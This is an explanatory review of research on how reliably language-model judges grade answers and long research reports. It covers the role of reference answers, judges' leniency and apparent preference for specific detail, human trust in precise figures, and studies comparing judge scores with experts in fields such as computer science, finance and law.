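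Whether the reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.69 when given expert references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o answers that experts had verified. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. With expert references, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a weaker judge, agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without them.

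Those judges are now old, but a much stronger one has the same problem. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two small Qwen3 models as judges of answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Some questions ask for a figure from one paper, and others for a median or a trend across many papers. The researchers computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which only 20.4% were correct.

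| Judge (November 2026 study) | Kappa with correct answer | Kappa without it | Wrong answers accepted without it | Right answers rejected without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

One of the six systems answered from memory, with no access to the papers, and was right only 4.2% of the time. Both Qwen judges ranked it first when they weren't given the correct answers. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the system's wrong answers.

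Showing Opus up to eight passages from the papers raised its kappa only from 0.56 to 0.58. Eight passages can't confirm a median drawn from hundreds of papers. Source material helps much more when it contains the facts in question. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges check claims with and without the source text. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates, where guessing scores 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Having the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

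One of their examples shows an error that cannot be seen in the text alone. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its sources did not give enough information. In three runs, a judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it. When the judge also saw the sources, it found that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

For open-ended analysis, a reference answer doesn't fully replace the sources. Seeing a news article raised a judge's precision, the share of its complaints that point to real errors, but most of that gain disappeared when Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary next to the article. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem with factual questions. Judges that relied on reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because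 the references were incomplete.

A judge that can't check details will let false ones pass. That alone doesn't explain why details would earn extra credit, since the judge could just as well mark down every figure it can't confirm. Opus partly did this when it rejected 31% of the correct answers about solar cells.

### What judges assume when they cannot check

Most of the evidence suggests that judges are too generous when they have no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that the scores of 12 judges on 5,000 prompts clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong when read alone. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges gave wrong answers too much credit in three languages. Adding a reference answer changed as many as 85% of the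 correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with human verdicts on a sample.

Models are similarly lenient when they check feedback on faulty computer programs. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET group at the National University of Singapore, reports how 14 models judged feedback on 366 programs. Most models accepted nearly all the good feedback but also most of the bad. A high rank on a chatbot leaderboard did not predict that a model would reject bad feedback.

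A small calculation shows how generosity can turn into a preference for specific claims. Suppose a vague claim is worth 1 point to the reader if true, and is true 90% of the time. A specific claim is worth 3 points if true, but is true only 20% of the time. False claims are worth nothing. The expected values are:

vague claim: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

specific claim: 3 × 0.2 = 0.6

The vague claim is the better choice. Suppose a judge scores the vague claim correctly, at 0.9, but can't check the specific one and scores it as if such claims were true 70% of the time. The specific claim then scores 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. It will get the higher score whenever the assumed rate is above 0.9 / 3, or 30%.

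The results for solar cells include judges on both sides of that line. Without being given the correct answers, Qwen3-8B accepted 62.1% of answers when only 20.4% were right. A judge that assumed answers were right at that 62.1% rate would value the specific claim at 1.86 and choose it. Opus accepted 23.0%, which would give the specific claim a value of 0.69, so it would choose the vague one. This may partly explain why strong judges usually resisted added detail in the tests of concreteness bias, though Han and colleagues did not compare vague answers with specific ones.

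Penalties for false claims have limited effect because they don't correct the judge's assumption about how often specific claims are true. Suppose a false vague claim loses 1 point and a false specific claim loses 3. The vague claim is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and the specific claim is worth 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8. But a judge that assumes the specific claim has a 70% chance of being true values it at 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, so it still prefers that claim. The penalty raises the probability above which the judge prefers the specific claim from 30% to about 63%, which is still below the assumed 70%.

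Preferring specific claims is reasonable when they are usually true. If 80% of them were true, the specific claim in the original example would be worth 2.4, and choosing it would be right. The fault is in not checking which situation applies. Suppose a judge could check the specific claim and choose the vague one whenever the specific one was false. If the truth of one claim doesn't depend on the other, its choices would be worth an average of

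3 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.32

instead of the 0.6 it would get by always choosing the specific claim. If 80% of specific claims were true, checking would raise the average only from 2.4 to 2.58. Checking is therefore worth most for writers who often invent details.

Opus's mistakes on solar cells fit a judge that goes by what is usually true. One of the six systems could query the device database and was right 52.6% of the time, while the next best was right 19.6% of the time. When Opus judged without seeing the correct answers, it accepted 46.6% of the database system's wrong answers, but only 6–11% of those from the systems that searched the text of papers. The researchers hid which system wrote each answer, but most batches contained answers from only one system, so Opus could have noticed a difference in quality. Mistakes in database queries may also be harder to see. When Opus saw the queries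 and their results, it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers.

### Prompts that list detail as a merit

In the calculation, the specific claim is worth three times as much as the vague one if both are true. A prompt can raise that ratio by instructing the judge to value detail. The MT-Bench prompts, for example, list "level of detail" among the factors to consider. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used another such prompt to check the data for training a judge. For requests for advice, it instructs the judge to reward "specificity to the actual situation" and adds that generic text loses to "targeted, concrete guidance", but for explanations it puts factual accuracy first.

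Advice can be specific in this sense, by fitting a person's situation, without giving exact details such as numbers. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's rating scheme for chatbots, which also scores specificity as part of quality. But a judge that can't check the facts may treat names and numbers as evidence that advice is specific.

Instructions for human graders can contain the same imbalance. Under the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), annotators mark "December" wrong if the correct answer is "December 20", but accept "December 20, in Paris" if the extra detail isn't false. This rule works for graders who know the facts. A grader who doesn't can easily see that the day is missing, but not that "in Paris" is false, so only the vague answer loses marks.

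There is little evidence that the words about detail in judge prompts cause much of the problem. Krumdick and colleagues told their judges to grade only correctness, and the judges still failed on questions they couldn't answer. Rephrasing the instructions made no meaningful difference. A separate 2024 comparison of judge prompts found that highly detailed instructions helped only a little. None of these tests removed only the words about detail from a prompt, which would have measured their effect directly.

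*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B on explanations of why a request had been denied. Each judge saw the case, the requester's goal and one explanation, then rated whether the stated reasons were correct. The judges gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Many of the reasons may have been correct, so the high scores alone prove little. But the scores barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, reaching only 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

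The same judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts named in an explanation would get the request approved. These ratings separated explanations that would work from those that wouldn't at 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.92 for Gemma and 0.67 for Qwen. The two questions measure different things and may not be equally hard, but at least two of the judges could reason well about the case when the question required it. A judge that approves nearly everything therefore doesn't always lack information. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a similar failure in citation judges, which accept claims that the cited passage doesn't support.

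### Familiar-looking text

Judges may also favour text that looks familiar, meaning text that a language model finds easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity. A model reads a text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives each word in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

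The 2024 comparison of prompts also found that perplexity sometimes matched human ratings better than a prompted judge did, especially for writing quality. Predictability can therefore help predict how people rate a text, but this doesn't show that judges rely on it. Judges' preference for their own writing is more direct evidence. According to research cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, this preference depends on how familiar the text is, as well as whether it came from the same family of models.

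Familiarity is a poor explanation for a preference for exact details, however, because exact details are hard to predict. If a model gives each of the seven words in "The city closed some of its libraries" a probability of 1/4, the sentence has a perplexity of 4. If it gives the six ordinary words in "The city closed 14 of its 52 libraries" a probability of 1/4 each and the two numbers 1/50 each, the perplexity rises to about 7.5. A judge that chose only by lowest perplexity would pick the vague sentence.

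A precise text could still benefit from familiarity if the judge responds to its form. An LLM judge will have been trained on many sentences that end with a 95% confidence interval, and such a sentence may look right whatever numbers it contains. To test this, researchers could compare a judge's ratings of false details in a familiar format with its ratings of the same details in an unusual one. Familiarity may better explain why some judges favour vague answers, since generic sentences are among the easiest to predict.

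### The human preference for precision

People also trust exact figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments that Jerez-Fernández and colleagues published in 2014. In the first, volunteers read other people's answers to geography questions and rated someone who answered "20.85 miles" as more confident than someone who answered "21 miles". In the second, they played a price-guessing game with suggestions from an audience, and preferred advisers who had suggested figures like $63 to those who had suggested round ones like $60. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite an earlier study in which people tended to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates.

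People sometimes prefer a precise answer even when they know it is wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster had participants rank estimates of uncertain quantities. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), a later paper by the same researchers, gives an example from this work. They told participants that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and asked which estimate was better, "140–150" or "50–300". About 90% chose the first, although only the second contains the correct number.

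Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy as the distance between the true answer and the middle of the range, divided by the range's width. This is (159 − 145) / 10 = 1.4 for the narrow range and (175 − 159) / 250 ≈ 0.06 for the wide one. The narrow range did much worse by this measure, but participants found it informative enough to make up for the error. Their choice was also sensible because the middle of the narrow range was slightly closer to the truth. Participants knew the answer, so their preference can't have come from a failure to check.

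Precision is a useful sign of knowledge if people give exact figures only when they have good grounds for them. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) found that the number of significant figures in an estimate helps predict how confident the person is. According to Zhang and Schwarz (2013), people rely more on fine-grained figures than on coarse ones, unless they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty.

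But people also give exact answers when they know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants choose how precisely to answer questions. Those who knew little often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, because a very broad answer would have given the listener almost no information. Participants in Yaniv and Foster (1997) gave ranges that contained the truth only 43% of the time, even when asked for ranges that would contain it 95% of the time. Language models can produce an exact figure whether or not they have any basis for it, so their precision is an even less reliable sign of knowledge.

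Whether precision predicts accuracy also depends on whether one compares questions or people. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) found that questions that drew narrower estimates on average were answered correctly more often, but people who gave narrower estimates were correct less often. Most people answer an easy question with a narrow range that is also right. But when people answer the same question, a narrower range is more likely to miss the truth. An LLM judge choosing between two reports on one question is comparing writers, so it can't assume that the more precise report is more likely to be right.

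People who evaluate AI-written text may make similar mistakes. Oliveira and colleagues had three academics evaluate chatbots' answers in three rounds. They report that as the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written errors pass. They also warn that dense text with many references "can create an illusion of validity". For example, when asked about a summit on AI and democracy that never took place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources on related topics. With only three evaluators, the study is better evidence that such mistakes happen than of how common they are.

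Judges could learn this habit from human preference data. Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener can reward an estimate for being informative immediately, but can reward it for being accurate only after learning the truth. Preference data usually records choices made soon after reading, so it may reflect informativeness but not accuracy. Specific answers did tend to win in the datasets behind *JudgeProfile*, though perhaps only because they were better.

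None of these studies traced the habit from human raters through training to a judge, and some evidence suggests it doesn't arise that way. The models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured features that people on average slightly disliked, so they hadn't simply copied human preferences. In *OffsetBias*, training on ordinary preference data made Llama 3 8B better at rejecting detailed wrong answers.

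## How closely do LLM judges match experts on long research reports?

LLM judges match experts only moderately on individual research reports, and how closely they match depends heavily on the judge model, the reports and what the experts are asked. In the most detailed study, experts agreed with each other only 55% of the time about which of two reports was better, and a judge agreed with them almost as often. Two of that judge's component scores were almost uncorrelated with the experts' overall preferences. Other studies from 2026 report correlations between judges and experts ranging from below zero to above 0.8. None of them measured whether a preference for specific detail causes the disagreement.

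### A judge with four scores

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested the judge behind ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI. The benchmark has 200 computer science questions from real users. AI systems answer them with long reports that cite published papers, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores:

- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.
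- Answer recall is the share of the points in a rubric that the report covers.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support the claims they are attached to.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The overall score is the average of the four scores. For example, a report scores 0.80 if 90% of its paragraphs are relevant, it covers 60% of the required points, 90% of its citations are useful, and its citations fully support 80% of its claims.

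The rubrics cover only substance, not style. An automated process using Claude Opus 4 collects candidate points from a pool of reports and merges them. Experts preferred these rubrics in 70% of comparisons with alternatives written by people or by an LLM working from memory.

None of the four scores rewards detail in itself. But the judge checks only whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

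### Five experts and three ways of asking them

Hwang and colleagues hired five raters through the freelance platform Upwork. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science, and the fifth was a mathematician who had rated computer science texts before.

In the largest part of the study, the raters received questions at random. For each question, they read reports by three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes per question. Ranking three reports yields three pairs, so the 200 questions gave 600 pairs. Two experts rated each pair.

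In the near-expert part, the four computer scientists each took five of the 20 questions, in or close to their own field. Before awarding medals, they also assessed the qualities that the judge scores by marking irrelevant paragraphs, rating the report's coverage on a five-point scale, and checking the citations for five to eight central claims.

For the deep-expert part, each of the five raters wrote five questions (25 in total) on topics they knew very well, then rated the reports in the same way.

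### Agreement on systems and on single reports

When questions were assigned at random, the judge agreed with the experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 55.0%. Because ties were allowed, random guessing would match an expert about a third of the time. On the pairs where both experts agreed, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time.

Many of the disagreements between experts involved ties. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for these cases would raise agreement between experts from 55.0% to 82.9%. Half credit can't add that much, because giving it for every disagreement would raise agreement only to 77.5%. Full credit could produce the reported increase, which would mean the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

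At system level, Kendall's τ between the judge's ranking and the experts' was 0.40. On individual reports it was 0.25. The combined rankings show where the system-level disagreement lies:

| System | Experts' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (Allen Institute) | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA, small fine-tuned model | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| Storm | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
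| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

The judge and the experts rank 4 of the 15 pairs of systems differently, and three of those pairs involve Elicit, a commercial research assistant. Without Elicit, the system-level correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and it reaches 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed. The study's formatting may have caused the disagreement over Elicit. Hwang and colleagues put all reports into the same format to hide which system wrote each one, and they suspect this made Elicit's reports harder to read. If so, the experts marked Elicit down for a fault its real users would not see.

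### Which correlations are near zero

The near-zero correlations in this study are between the judge's relevance and recall scores and the experts' overall preferences. The judge's overall score correlated more strongly with those preferences, at 0.50 for near-experts and 0.25 for deep experts. The table gives Kendall's τ on individual reports. The "preference" columns compare each of the judge's scores with the experts' medals, and the "same quality" columns compare each score with the experts' ratings of the same quality.

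| Judge's score (Gemini 2.5 Flash, March 2026 study) | Near-experts, preference | Near-experts, same quality | Deep experts, preference | Deep experts, same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Answer relevance | 0.00 | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
| Answer recall | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Citation precision | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Citation recall | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

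An expert may notice two stray paragraphs in a report and still prefer it because its sources are better, so a near-zero correlation between the judge's relevance scores and experts' preferences does not mean that the judge measured relevance badly. When the experts rated relevance itself, the correlation rose to 0.26 for near-experts and 0.23 for deep experts. The correlation for recall rose more among near-experts, from 0.00 to 0.49. The judge was therefore measuring, imperfectly, something that experts recognised, but their preferences also depended on other things.

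The relevance result is also more reliable than the recall result. When Hwang and colleagues reran the judge on the much larger set of randomly assigned questions, relevance again had almost no correlation with preference (−0.07), but recall had a weak positive correlation (0.15). The 0.00 for recall among near-experts may therefore be partly due to chance.

Experts also valued different things. One rater's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims, so no single score can predict the preferences of both.

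The experts and the judge disagreed about citations partly because the experts chose which claims to check, and often chose different ones from the judge. In a follow-up, 15 researchers and the judge checked the same 80 claims. The judge agreed with the researchers 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported it. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Other studies also found that judges were generous when they had no reference answer, although this judge had excerpts from the cited papers.

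### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can imitate a general researcher in a field but not someone who knows the exact topic. The fall in the overall correlation from 0.50 to 0.25 points that way, but the evidence is thin. The judge agreed with near-experts on 65.0% of 60 pairs and with deep experts on 57.3% of 75 pairs. If every pair were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

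√(0.650 × 0.350 / 60 + 0.573 × 0.427 / 75) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4 percentage points, which is more than the difference of 7.7 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since each question supplied three of the pairs.

The two groups differed in more than expertise. The deep experts wrote their own questions, they included the mathematician, and they read reports by a system called Falcon in place of Elicit's. Any of these differences could have affected agreement.

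A further experiment gives some support to a difference between near-experts and deep experts. Hwang and colleagues took ten questions from each group and showed the raters 151 places where they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, with the judge's reasoning where it existed. Raters could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Both groups kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective, and this contrast was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

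### Similar systems and other judge models

Agreement depends strongly on how different the compared systems are:

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two ScholarQA systems | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| ScholarQA and Perplexity | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The judge agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other when one system was clearly better, but less often when the two systems were close. A developer deciding whether a new version improves on the last one is usually comparing two close systems, so the 83.7% is a poor measure of how useful the judge would be for that decision.

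Hwang and colleagues also list figures from other benchmarks of research reports. Agreement between LLM judges and experts ranges from 50% on OpenScholar to 75% on ResearchQA, with DeepResearch Bench at 71.3%. Agreement between experts ranges from 68% to 84%. These benchmarks compared three or four systems instead of six and handled ties differently, so their higher figures don't mean their judges are better.

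Other judge models gave similar results on the randomly assigned questions. Hwang and colleagues reran Gemini 2.5 Flash and tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5. Overall agreement with experts ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%, and τ on individual reports ranged from 0.22 to 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with its reasoning turned off. Relevance had no useful correlation with preference for any of them (−0.14 to 0.01). The judges' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, so replacing one judge with another mostly reproduced the disagreements with experts. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

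### Literature reviews by people and by AI

The choice of judge made more difference in a larger study. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 votes from 105 people with experience of writing AI papers. Each expert was matched to topics they knew, taken from well-cited survey papers. For each topic, an expert compared two anonymous literature reviews and chose the better one on four qualities and on overall usefulness as a starting point for research. The expert could also declare a tie or say that both were bad. The reviews were written by people and by nine AI systems.

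Zhao and colleagues then had Qwen3-235B judge 500 of the comparisons. The judge automatically got half credit if the expert had declared a tie or rejected both reviews, so guessing between the two reviews would score about 50%.

| Quality (August 2026 study) | Judge with experts | Experts with each other | Two judges with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
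| Claim support | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

The last column compares Qwen3-235B with DeepSeek-V3.2. The two judges agreed with each other far more often than Qwen agreed with the experts, which suggests that the judges share preferences that the experts don't have.

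The gap is widest for overall usefulness, where the experts agreed with each other 86.1% of the time and the judge agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. But the experts barely agreed with each other about claim support, the quality closest to accuracy, so their ratings don't provide a firm standard for evaluating the judge. On research suggestions, the judge agreed with experts more often than they agreed with each other. The figures for agreement between experts may also rest on only 36 comparisons, since all five are multiples of 1/36.

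Qwen's ranking of the systems on overall usefulness had a correlation of 0.467 (Spearman's ρ) with the experts' ranking. Nearly all of the disagreement was about the human-written reviews, which the experts ranked first and Qwen ranked eighth out of ten. The experts preferred the AI systems in only 208 of 904 decided comparisons against these reviews (23.0%). Without the human reviews, the two published rankings put the nine AI systems in almost the same order, with a correlation of about 0.97. With them, the correlation is 0.64. The reported 0.467 may be lower because it uses only the expert votes on the 500 sampled comparisons.

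So the judge distinguished stronger AI systems from weaker ones but greatly undervalued human writing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it mistook fluent, model-like prose for quality, but they didn't test this by changing the prose while keeping the content the same.

Stronger judges did better with the same simple prompt. The correlation on overall usefulness was 0.636 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.770 for GPT-5.4 and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5.4's correlation on claim support was only 0.370.

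Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges three research gaps that human authors had identified and the experts' verdicts on six earlier comparisons, chosen for their similarity to the one being judged. This raised Qwen's correlation with the experts from 0.467 to 0.792 and Claude's to 0.976. Randomly chosen examples raised Qwen's only to 0.634. Since most of the original disagreement was about human-written reviews, part of the gain may come from examples showing that experts prefer them.

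### Investment research

The choice of judge mattered even more in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), an April study of reports that help investors decide whether to buy a company's shares. Haque and colleagues collected one report on each of eight companies from each of four AI research systems. Eight finance experts and three LLM judges graded the 32 reports as poor, fair, good or excellent on comprehensiveness, coherence, quality of assumptions and analytical depth. At least two experts graded each report.

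| Judge (April 2026 study) | Agreement with experts | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 0.16 |

The three judges and the experts all worked from the same guidance, which included definitions of each quality, descriptions and examples of each grade, and rules for when to lower a grade. This may help explain GPT-5's high agreement with the experts, though it didn't help Claude Sonnet 4, which never matched them on the reports by Perplexity. Gemini's correlation with the experts was almost as high as GPT-5's but its agreement was much lower, which means it often ranked reports in the same order as the experts while giving them different grades.

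Even when LLM judges and experts agree closely on these qualities, their grades are weak evidence of whether a report is accurate. Under the guidance for assumptions, a report should give magnitudes, units and time horizons, which a writer can supply whether or not they are right. Haque and colleagues therefore checked accuracy separately, using other LLMs to compare claims with their cited sources. Among the AI systems, Gemini's research tool got the highest average grade from GPT-5, 2.31 out of 4, but its sources supported only 69.6% of its claims. OpenAI's tool averaged 2.02, and its sources supported 86.0% of its claims. Some of Gemini's shortfall came from links that were too generic or inaccessible to check, but a larger share of its claims were also missing from the cited source (17.3%, against 11.2% for OpenAI's).

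### Long texts of several kinds

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, which combines six datasets of long texts with human judgments. Chen and colleagues tested eight judges, each with no help, with a rubric, with a reference text, and with both. The 32 combinations averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4%. These averages include short stories and answers to reasoning problems, so the results for research texts are more informative here.

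One dataset contains 200 Chinese research reports that three experts scored for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. Another contains four surveys on each of 41 computer science topics, one written by people and three by AI systems. Two experts ranked the four surveys on each topic by content, which included factual accuracy, coverage and depth. In the table, accuracy is the share of pairs of reports that the judge put in the same order as the experts.

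| Judge (June 2026 study) | Research reports, accuracy without rubric | Research reports, accuracy with rubric | Survey content, Spearman's ρ without rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.3% | 72.0% | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.3% | 72.0% | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.7% | 70.7% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Max | 55.0% | 71.3% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.3% | 69.0% | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | 71.0% | −0.07 |

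On the research reports, a rubric brought every judge to about 70% agreement with the experts, close to the 68.4% reported between the experts themselves. On the surveys, judges given identical texts ranged from a strong correlation with experts to none. GPT-5.2's correlation of −0.07 reflects the judge's own ranking of content, unlike the near-zero figures from Hwang and colleagues. With a rubric, its correlation fell to −0.34. Other judges did well on the same surveys, so the task is possible for an LLM.

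The judges did worse on two other datasets. Eight graduate students with a background in medicine or biology chose the more insightful review in each of 90 pairs of medical reviews, and the judges agreed with them 49.8% of the time on average. GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of these pairs when the order of the reviews changed. The judges' average accuracy was 44.6% on 640 reports in Chinese and English. The raters of those reports assessed structure, presentation and bias without checking every fact, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that a judge recognises accurate reports. Chen and colleagues also counted refusals and prompts that were too long as errors, which lowers some of the figures.

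Two of their examples show how a long answer can mislead a judge. In one, a user asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer runs to about 12,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and explains the software at length, but has only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87. In the other, a user asks about Streamable HTTP, a way of sending data, and the answer mostly describes a different streaming method. Qwen3-Max treated the two methods as the same and scored the answer 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. The chemistry example fits the idea that judges reward apparent coverage, but two chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

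### Does a preference for specific detail explain the low agreement?

No published study appears to have found a near-zero correlation between LLM judges and experts on factual or analytical reports and also tested whether specificity was the cause. The link between specificity and the low correlation is therefore an inference. To test it, researchers would have to measure or vary the amount of detail in the reports and check whether the gap between judges' and experts' ratings changed with it, which none of the four studies did.

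Some of their results are consistent with the link. The judge in the Allen Institute study accepted citations that researchers rejected, and such a judge will give undeserved credit to reports with many cited details. A preference for detail could also be one of the tastes that LLM judges share with each other but not with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that GPT-4o overrated answers to a Polish legal exam mainly on their use of legal provisions and their logic, but it doesn't separate how many provisions the answers cited from whether they cited the right ones.

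The studies also offer other explanations for low agreement, including differences in experts' priorities, systems of similar quality, the reformatting of Elicit's reports and Qwen's low ranking of human writing. Most of the reports come from systems built to find and cite sources. If those reports contain similar amounts of detail, a preference for detail can't explain much of the difference in their scores.

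*WHO PREFERS STRUCTURED REASONING?*, a 2026 conference paper, comes closest to a joint test, and it found a different cause. It compares two ways of having an LLM analyse a collection of documents on machine learning, hand surgery or defence policy. One uses a single prompt, and the other takes the model through several steps, such as identifying hidden assumptions and looking for what the documents left out. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all favoured the multi-step version. When judges from two model families compared the analyses without scoring criteria, they chose the multi-step version 96.2% of the time.

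Four experts compared the two versions blind and disagreed. One preferred the multi-step analysis for its depth, one saw no meaningful difference, and two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. Those two thought the assumptions that the judges had rewarded most were obvious to anyone in the field. The paper concludes that judges reward making implicit things explicit, while experts want information they don't already have. Four experts are too few to establish that, but in this comparison the judges preferred the version that two experts found less concrete.

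## What do experts mark down that LLM judges miss?

Experts mark down misapplied sources, weak reasoning, and outdated or harmful advice that LLM judges often miss. The clearest example is a Polish legal exam, where an LLM judge gave three rulings nearly full marks for their use of law, while the official examiners gave them zero. The gaps are smaller for student essays and medical advice. Many of the missed faults don't involve false details, so an LLM judge that stopped rewarding false details would still disagree with experts.

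### Rulings in a Polish legal exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must write a ruling on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, a study from November 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6 (a much smaller Polish model) each wrote a ruling within the exam's time limit. The official exam committee marked the three rulings, and then GPT-4o marked them using criteria the researchers took from the committee's documents. To pass, a ruling needs at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

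| Criterion (maximum points) | Committee: GPT-4.1 | Committee: Claude | Committee: Bielik | GPT-4o: GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o: Claude | GPT-4o: Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the ruling (20) | 18 | 10 | 1 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 8 | 4 | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
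| **Total (100)** | **37** | **30** | **8** | **88** | **90** | **85** |

GPT-4o's totals are on average 62.7 points higher than the committee's. Legal provisions account for 28 points of that difference and the analysis of the facts for 20.7. Language and style account for only 2.3, partly because they carry fewer marks. GPT-4o gave 80% of the available marks for language, compared with the committee's 57%, and 93% for legal provisions, compared with the committee's 0%. Their language scores differed by only one point for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but by five for Bielik.

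The gap on logic is only 5.3 points, although the researchers name logic as a main source of disagreement. This may be because the facts criterion also covers whether the decision follows from the evidence. The logic scores are hard to compare because GPT-4o's instructions describe the logic criterion as the wording of the final decision.

GPT-4o also failed to separate the better rulings from the worst one. The committee's totals span 29 points and GPT-4o's span 5, with Claude's ruling ahead of GPT-4.1's. One examiner said that GPT-4.1's ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and the committee admitted that it had shared this impression at first.

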